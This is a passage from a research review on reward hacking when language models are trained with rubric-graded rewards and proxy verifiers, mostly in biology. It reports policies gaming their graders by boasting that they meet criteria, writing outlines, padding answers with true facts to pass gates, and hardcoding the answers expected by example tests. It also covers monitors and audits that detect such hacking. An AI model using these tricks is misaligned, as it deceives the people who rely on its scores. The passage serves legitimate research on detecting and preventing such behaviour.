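The false credit also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the groups at that step, all eight answers got full marks, so GRPO had no difference in rubric scores to learn from.

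Changing the teacher's instructions didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked the teacher simply to write a complete answer, the policy learned to produce outlines. When it was asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes telling the reader to discuss the performance implications and provide a quantitative example, without doing either. The judge gave the notes 30 out of 30. For AARS, the equivalent would be "Identify the pathway from AARS to ATAD2B and rule out the main alternatives", which is good advice but not an explanation.

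Using *on-policy distillation* as the first stage worked much better. The smaller model writes its own answer, and the teacher, which can see the rubric, assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point. The smaller model learns to match those probabilities instead of copying finished answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suspect that the teacher's finished answers contained boasts, which the policy trained on them copied and the judge then rewarded.

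### Stronger judges and stricter marking

A stronger judge has the best evidence of the remedies with published numbers. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut the exploitation rate at the end of training from 65–75% to below 30%. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained model's answer won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model's.

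Better instructions can make an existing judge stricter with little extra work. When Wang and colleagues regraded the boastful answers, nearly all of the drop in the average score came from the new instructions. Checking that the quotations supported the credit lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404. So the judge could tell a boast from a derivation, but did not do so until instructed. However, the researchers wrote those instructions after seeing the trick, and did not train a policy against the stricter grading. Such a policy might find another trick.

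A program can help check criteria that have an exact answer, such as a number or a time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied questions about images, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the right one. This lowered the rate of false credit from 15.1% to 11.5% on responses that never stated a final answer, and from 21.2% to 18.0% on responses written to fool the grader. The model doing the extraction must not see the right answer, or it tends to report that answer even when the response doesn't contain it. In the AARS case, a program could check a claim about where in the cell AARS works, but not whether a stress programme changed ATAD2B.

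All the evidence for stronger judges depends on the panel, whose members are also language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked these models against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
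| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

Scores around 80 are similar to the agreement between human experts on comparable tests. But the strong training judge was as good as the panel by the experts' standard. When the two disagree, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, so panel errors may account for some of the 15–28% exploitation with the strong judge.

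The panel could also be too lenient. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, which may partly reflect shared mistakes. If all three overrate the same stress-response explanation, the panel will never count credit for it as false. The experts marked answers by GPT-4, an old model that had not been trained against any of these judges. Nobody has checked whether the panel still agrees with experts on answers from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

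### Changing the rubric

An approach that needs fewer resources is to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.

Dropout leaves the average ranking of answers unchanged but adds noise, especially to leads that depend on a single criterion. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, every answer's lead over its group halves on average, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels that. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 0.25 each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and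 0.25 for the second. This is meant to make a policy slower to learn tricks that satisfy one criterion than to learn broad improvements. But an answer that claims to meet every requirement would keep its advantage whichever criteria remain.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the models' answers on two other tests. The table shows the average scores Claude gave, in per cent, late in training (steps 400–600).

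| Model | Test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The improvements in science look real, but those in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice only for the 4B model in medicine. Those runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the second score is no better than training without dropout.

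Criterion dropout only slows the decline. The 8B model's science score peaked at 67.5% without dropout and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Stopping either run near its peak, around step 200, would have prevented far more of the loss than dropout did.

Dropout works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* removes similar criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of model and test, though the largest gain is doubtful because it is measured against the weaker of two repeated runs. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged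 (27.0% against 28.2% for the 8B model in medicine).

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric is missing. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for these gaps before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks the revision. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In a simple example, a rubric about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, until a revision adds a check for that error.

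Grading with RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt reached 70.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from adding more criteria.

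The researchers also trained three policies on RubricArmor's rubrics and compared them with policies trained on rubrics from other methods. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures, including every one that corrects for length or style. This is indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not track false credit during training.

An attacker of this kind might well write the answer that places the AARS enzyme on the ATAD2B gene, which would lead to a new criterion about where AARS works. But the criterion would be added only if the second model recognised the defect. That model could reject a claim that contradicts established biology, but it would pass a plausible pathway that no one has tested, which is the kind of claim a rubric has to judge in place of an experiment.

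A policy may also invent tricks that no attacker thought of. Rewriting the rubric during training, in response to the policy's latest answers, would address this directly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work proposing this. They list it as a next step, along with adding more criteria that penalise errors, but they tested neither.

### Knowing when to stop

Since quality often peaks and then falls, stopping at the right moment would avoid much of the damage. The training judge's score can't show when that is, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write ten answers, and calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. With ℓ for the average log-probability per token, the gap is

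$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big).$$

It is normally negative, and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric in view. Answers written with the rubric in view are a good target because they score well even before training. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the model could see the rubric, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without it.

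The gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The loss prevented is small in these runs. In the science run that Rubric Dropout started from, where quality fell by more than 20 points, a signal that worked as well would prevent a much larger loss.

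Another approach is to look for hacking in the answers themselves. CHERRL presents an agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and estimates when hacking began, without being told what bias to look for. Over the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average, though most of that error came from the run with the fixed format. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

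The self-internalization gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a poor rubric. In medical training with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

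## How should proxy verifiers be combined and checked against experiments?

A second verifier may catch errors that the first one misses. rbio1 offers a test of this for gene perturbations, because Istrate and colleagues trained some models on rewards from both their simulator and real measurements. These are the results with one fifth of the full training data:

| Source of rewards | F1 | Real changes found | Unchanged pairs recognized |
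|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.588 | 69% | 89% |
| Experiments | 0.578 | 74% | 87% |
| Simulator, then experiments | 0.623 | 77% | 89% |
| Experiments, then simulator | 0.641 | 75% | 91% |
| Random mixture of both | 0.648 | 74% | 91% |

All three combinations beat either source alone. The mixture leads by 0.06 to 0.07, and each figure has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. These standard errors come from sampling the same trained model five times, so they don't include variation between training runs. With the step-by-step prompt, the mixture scored 0.716, slightly higher than SUMMER's 0.695.

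The two verifiers scored separate sets of prompts, so the gain can't come from checking one verdict against another. The combined models may have benefited from a wider range of prompts. Mixing the verifiers also reduces the reward for some tricks, since a habit that exploits only the simulator gets nothing extra on the prompts with measured answers.

The order of training mattered more when one source was the Gene Ontology. Training on its facts first and then on experiments or the simulator worked better than the reverse order. Istrate and colleagues explain that later training on experiments corrects the excess of "yes" answers left by the Gene Ontology stage. They think knowledge added late dilutes the experimental signal, and recommend starting with broad, noisy data and finishing with better data.

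There may be a simpler reason. The Gene Ontology reward doesn't depend on whether the model answers "yes" or "no", so a model that finishes training on it can drift back towards "yes" without losing any reward. The simulator and the experiments both check the answer, and their order made little difference. Whichever explanation is right, the last stage of training should check whatever matters most.

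### What reinforcement learning adds outside the training domain

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the order of training stages more broadly, with over 100 models. In one task, the model sees a disease, a cell type and five genes with numerical summaries of their activity, and must pick the best drug target. The researchers withheld three cell types from training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 20% for guessing.

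| Training | Familiar cell types | Withheld cell types |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1 pass through the data | 54.7% | 60.8% |
| Imitation, 4 passes | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| Imitation, 4 passes, then reinforcement learning, 1 pass | 65.3% | 88.2% |
| Imitation, 4 passes, then reinforcement learning, 8 passes | 73.3% | 95.1% |

More imitation training improved the model on familiar cells but harmed it on unfamiliar ones, and reinforcement learning more than reversed the harm. The last row is odd because a model should not do 22 points better on unfamiliar cells than on familiar ones. The 102 withheld questions may be easier or may allow a shortcut. When the researchers withheld a disease instead, reinforcement learning raised the same model's accuracy on it from 54.7% to 68.9%, a more believable gain.

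Some imitation was still necessary. With eight passes in total, one pass of imitation and seven of reinforcement learning gave 77.7% on the withheld disease. Reinforcement learning alone gave 66.2%, and imitation alone gave 56.8%. (A pass of reinforcement learning uses more computing power, so this isn't a comparison at equal cost.)

These rewards compared the model's final answer with a known one, so the results show the benefit of a good check rather than a proxy. Fesser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish biological reasoning from shortcuts that give correct answers. Their small audit for reward hacking counted answers in the right format that named the wrong gene. But every answer had a valid format, so this count equals the error rate and could not have revealed a new form of reward hacking.

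An audit of explanations should include genes and cell lines that were not used in training. If biologists had tested the study's imitation models only on familiar cell types, they would have seen steady progress while accuracy on other cells was falling.

### When do two verifiers share an error?

In Fesser and colleagues' protein task, a sample prompt lists provisional Gene Ontology terms, and the reward measures how well the terms in the model's answer match the recorded ones. The model can earn credit for correct provisional terms just by copying them. Comparing its score with that of a program that only copies would show how much the model contributes beyond copying.

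Two verifiers can overlap in the same way. Suppose that each accepts 20% of bad explanations and rejects 10% of good ones, and that an explanation earns the reward only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, just 4% of bad explanations pass (0.2 × 0.2), although 19% of good ones now fail. The gap 1 − a − b, which determines how strongly training favors good explanations, rises from 0.70 to 0.77. If the verifiers always make the same errors, the gap stays at 0.70 and the extra verifier adds nothing. In between, when the correlation between their false acceptances is ρ, the share of bad explanations that pass is

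$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a),$$

or 12% at ρ = 0.5.

rbio1's simulator and the Gene Ontology probably come close to independence. The simulator learned from RNA measurements, and it represented genes by arbitrary labels, by patterns of joint activity or by protein sequences, none of which came from the Gene Ontology. A flaw in the RNA data might lead it to predict wrongly that silencing AARS changes ATAD2B. The same flaw would not make the Gene Ontology misplace the AARS enzyme within the cell. So a record of where the enzyme works can count against the story in which it sits on the ATAD2B gene, whatever the simulator predicts.

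Suppose that a well-known paper wrongly reports that the main regulator of the stress programme binds next to ATAD2B, and curators add the claim to a knowledge base. A simulator that bases its predictions on such databases, as Wei and colleagues' VCWorld does, then predicts the change for the wrong reason. A language-model judge was also trained on the paper. The knowledge base, the simulator and the judge therefore all support the stress explanation.

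When verifiers all rely on the same paper, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. With the error rates above, one approval multiplies the odds that an explanation is good by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the odds start even, three independent approvals would raise the probability to 99%, but three approvals that all derive from one paper count as only one, which raises it to 82%.

Researchers can measure how much two verifiers' errors overlap by testing both on explanations that experiments have already refuted, if they have enough of them. Suppose each verifier accepts 40 of 200 refuted explanations. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 8 of the same explanations, so an overlap of 30 would suggest that the errors have a common source. Researchers need to repeat this test during training, because training makes bad explanations that pass both verifiers more common.

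### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose a knowledge base and a judge each score an explanation from 0 to 1. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, such as the average. Another is the minimum, which takes the lower score. A gate uses one score as a pass-or-fail check, giving zero to explanations that fail and the other score to those that pass. With abstention, an explanation that a verifier can't assess gets no reward and no penalty. In the illustrative table below, the gate gives the judge's score to explanations with a knowledge-base score of at least 0.5.

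| Answer | Knowledge base | Judge | Average | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress programme, plainly written | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AARS sits on the ATAD2B gene, well written | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The same, padded with true facts about AARS | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A cautious answer that names no mechanism | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

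Averaging the scores lets good writing make up for a bad mechanism, so the invention scores higher than the stress programme. Taking the minimum prevents this but favors the cautious answer, which has no weak point because it claims so little. With the minimum, a single faulty verifier can also give a good explanation a low overall score. The gate stops the plain invention but not the padded one, because a policy can reach the threshold by including enough recorded facts.

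Abstention creates the same kind of loophole that single elements did for the crystal generator. A fifth answer that explains the change through an obscure protein the knowledge base doesn't cover would get an advantage of zero, while the stress programme gets −0.90 under the average.

A gate works best when it checks for contradictions with well-established facts instead of matches, because padding an answer can't make up for a contradiction. A weighted sum can combine the remaining, less certain evidence. Explanations that the verifiers can't assess or sharply disagree on are good candidates for an experiment.

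The weights in a sum can also misrepresent how much each score matters. Under GRPO, a score influences the result only as far as it varies within a group. If the knowledge-base scores in a group run from 0.60 to 0.62 and the judge's from 0.2 to 0.9, the judge's scores have almost all the influence, even with equal weights. Istrate and colleagues rescaled the Gene Ontology rewards to address differences in scale. A score equal to the running average becomes 0.5, unusually high or low scores move towards 1 or 0, and clipping keeps all scores between 0 and 1.

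*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) combines scores in a similar way for proposals in AI research. A frozen language model predicts how much each proposed experiment would improve performance, without running it. The researchers normalize these predictions across tasks and clip the extreme ones, then add terms for validity, novelty and diversity. Clipping limits the effect of a single prediction that is far too optimistic, but it doesn't help if the predictor is slightly too optimistic about a whole class of proposals, because each of those predictions stays below the limit.

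### Auditing the highest scores

No formula for combining scores can reveal an error that every verifier shares, so researchers also need a check that isn't used in the reward. A panel of other language models is cheap, but it may share the judge's mistakes, so at least part of the check should use experiments.

Suppose the verifiers have given credit to 10,000 explanations and a laboratory can test 100, chosen at random. If all 100 hold up, the true rate of false credit p could still be above zero. The largest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

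$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05,$$

which gives p = 2.95%, or about 295 false explanations. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 tests without a failure. If the experiment itself exposes only 80% of false explanations, the limit after 100 tests rises to about 3.7%.

A low average error rate can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the only false explanations are the 100 with the highest scores, as one would expect if the policy has found a trick that earns full marks. The overall error rate is only 1%, but a biologist who tests the ten highest-scoring explanations will waste all ten experiments. A random audit of 100 explanations has a 36% chance of missing every false one, and otherwise will probably find one or two, which looks tolerable.

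Testing those ten first would expose the trick immediately. Even if only half of the top 100 were false, ten tests there would have about a 0.1% chance of finding none. But testing only the top explanations can't give the overall false-credit rate, so it makes sense to divide the tests. With 50 tests among the top 100 explanations and 50 among the rest, finding no false explanations in the second group would still allow a false-credit rate of up to 5.8% there. That uncertainty is reasonable to accept in exchange for a close look at the explanations that people will act on and that training reinforces most.

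Experimental results stop being independent once researchers train on them. Google Research's *Smarter nucleic acid design with NucleoBench and AdaBeam* describes the usual workflow for designing DNA and RNA: a model proposes sequences, a laboratory tests the most promising ones, and researchers may then retrain the model on the results. Audit results also lose their independence, though more slowly, if researchers repeatedly use the same set to choose between versions of a policy. Researchers should therefore set some results aside and leave them unused until the end.

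### Predicting when hacking will start

Audits would take less work if researchers knew when to expect reward hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this before training begins. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploit a loophole. Their tasks are programming problems with two known loopholes. In one, the model can write its own tests. In the other, it can see the example tests and write a program that only returns the answers they expect.

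SimHack doesn't model the policy's billions of parameters. For each prompt, it tracks three probabilities, which are the chances of a correct answer, a hack or anything else. At each step it draws imaginary answers from these probabilities and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

S holds the probabilities for all prompts, B is the batch of simulated answers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The β term lets a successful hack on one prompt make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns both terms from real training runs and can then simulate a run with different settings.

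Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict eight kinds of run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs with the target settings. SimHack was more accurate because onset varies a lot from run to run and it can average over 100 simulated runs. It also ranked the settings by risk fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

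The researchers then used it to choose the order of training problems. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four orders chosen this way than with four ordinary ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one of the ordinary orders was designed to put the problems most prone to hacking first. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking begin earlier.

So did sampling more answers per prompt. This is a problem for explanations, because a larger group of answers is as likely to include a rare trick as an equally rare true explanation.

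The initial rate of hacking predicted onset poorly, which is another reason not to rely on one audit before training. SimHack also needs a label for every answer in its reference runs, and the full dataset of 325 runs contains more than 19 million answers. A program can label code answers. For explanations, it could count a known trick, such as the phrase "a well-documented stress response", but it could not recognize a false mechanism that nobody has tested.

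### Experiments as the reward

Laboratory results could be part of the reward instead of being saved for audits. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that this is difficult because tests in biology are slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a model has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Zitnik adds that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

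Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories, says it uses reinforcement learning across both simulations and laboratory experiments. Its *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes the laboratories as a verifier that supplies the reward signal. The company also trains existing models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, on data from these laboratories, according to its *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit*.

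Experiments can already be run in large numbers. Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) reports that the company's platform has designed, made and tested over 950,000 sequences of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, and has fed each result back into its model. An rbio1 run needs at least 400,000 scores. The company also reports that its treatment for reprogramming immune cells inside the body beat a benchmark in non-human primates after six months and at a tenth of the typical cost.

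The time experiments take is a harder limit than the number a lab can run. Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, the notes to an interview with two of Lila's leaders, reports that the company rebuilt a test of how materials absorb gas so that it runs about 2,500 times faster. Experiments on cells can't be sped up this way, because nobody can make the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, work faster. If each round of experiments took a week, six months would allow 26 rounds, whereas rbio1 trained for 100,000 steps in ten days. Laboratory rewards therefore suit a few large updates better than many small ones.

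Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes a similar loop, in which AI agents use laboratory robots to design molecules in repeated cycles. It reports proteins that bind strongly to cancer targets.

In these examples, the laboratory measures whether a design works. A messenger RNA that lasts longer is a success whatever the reason, so the reward need not depend on the model's explanation. Latent Space describes the model's written reasoning as an "unreliable narrator" and notes that the model sometimes skips the experiment and is still right. Comparing the same model trained with and without laboratory rewards would show how much the experiments contribute, but testing its explanations would require different experiments.

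Such a test could be cheaper than it sounds, because one experiment can score all the explanations the policy gives for a prompt. If the policy offers four explanations of the ATAD2B change, a laboratory can silence AARS and the stress sensor together and compare the result with what each explanation predicts. A thousand prompts would then need about a thousand experiments rather than four thousand, and a pooled screen could run many of them at once.

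The reward would still be a proxy, because cells that lack both AARS and the stress sensor might mostly die, and the few survivors could have unusual levels of ATAD2B for reasons unrelated to either explanation. A policy trained on many such experiments might learn which predictions tend to come true in dying cells.
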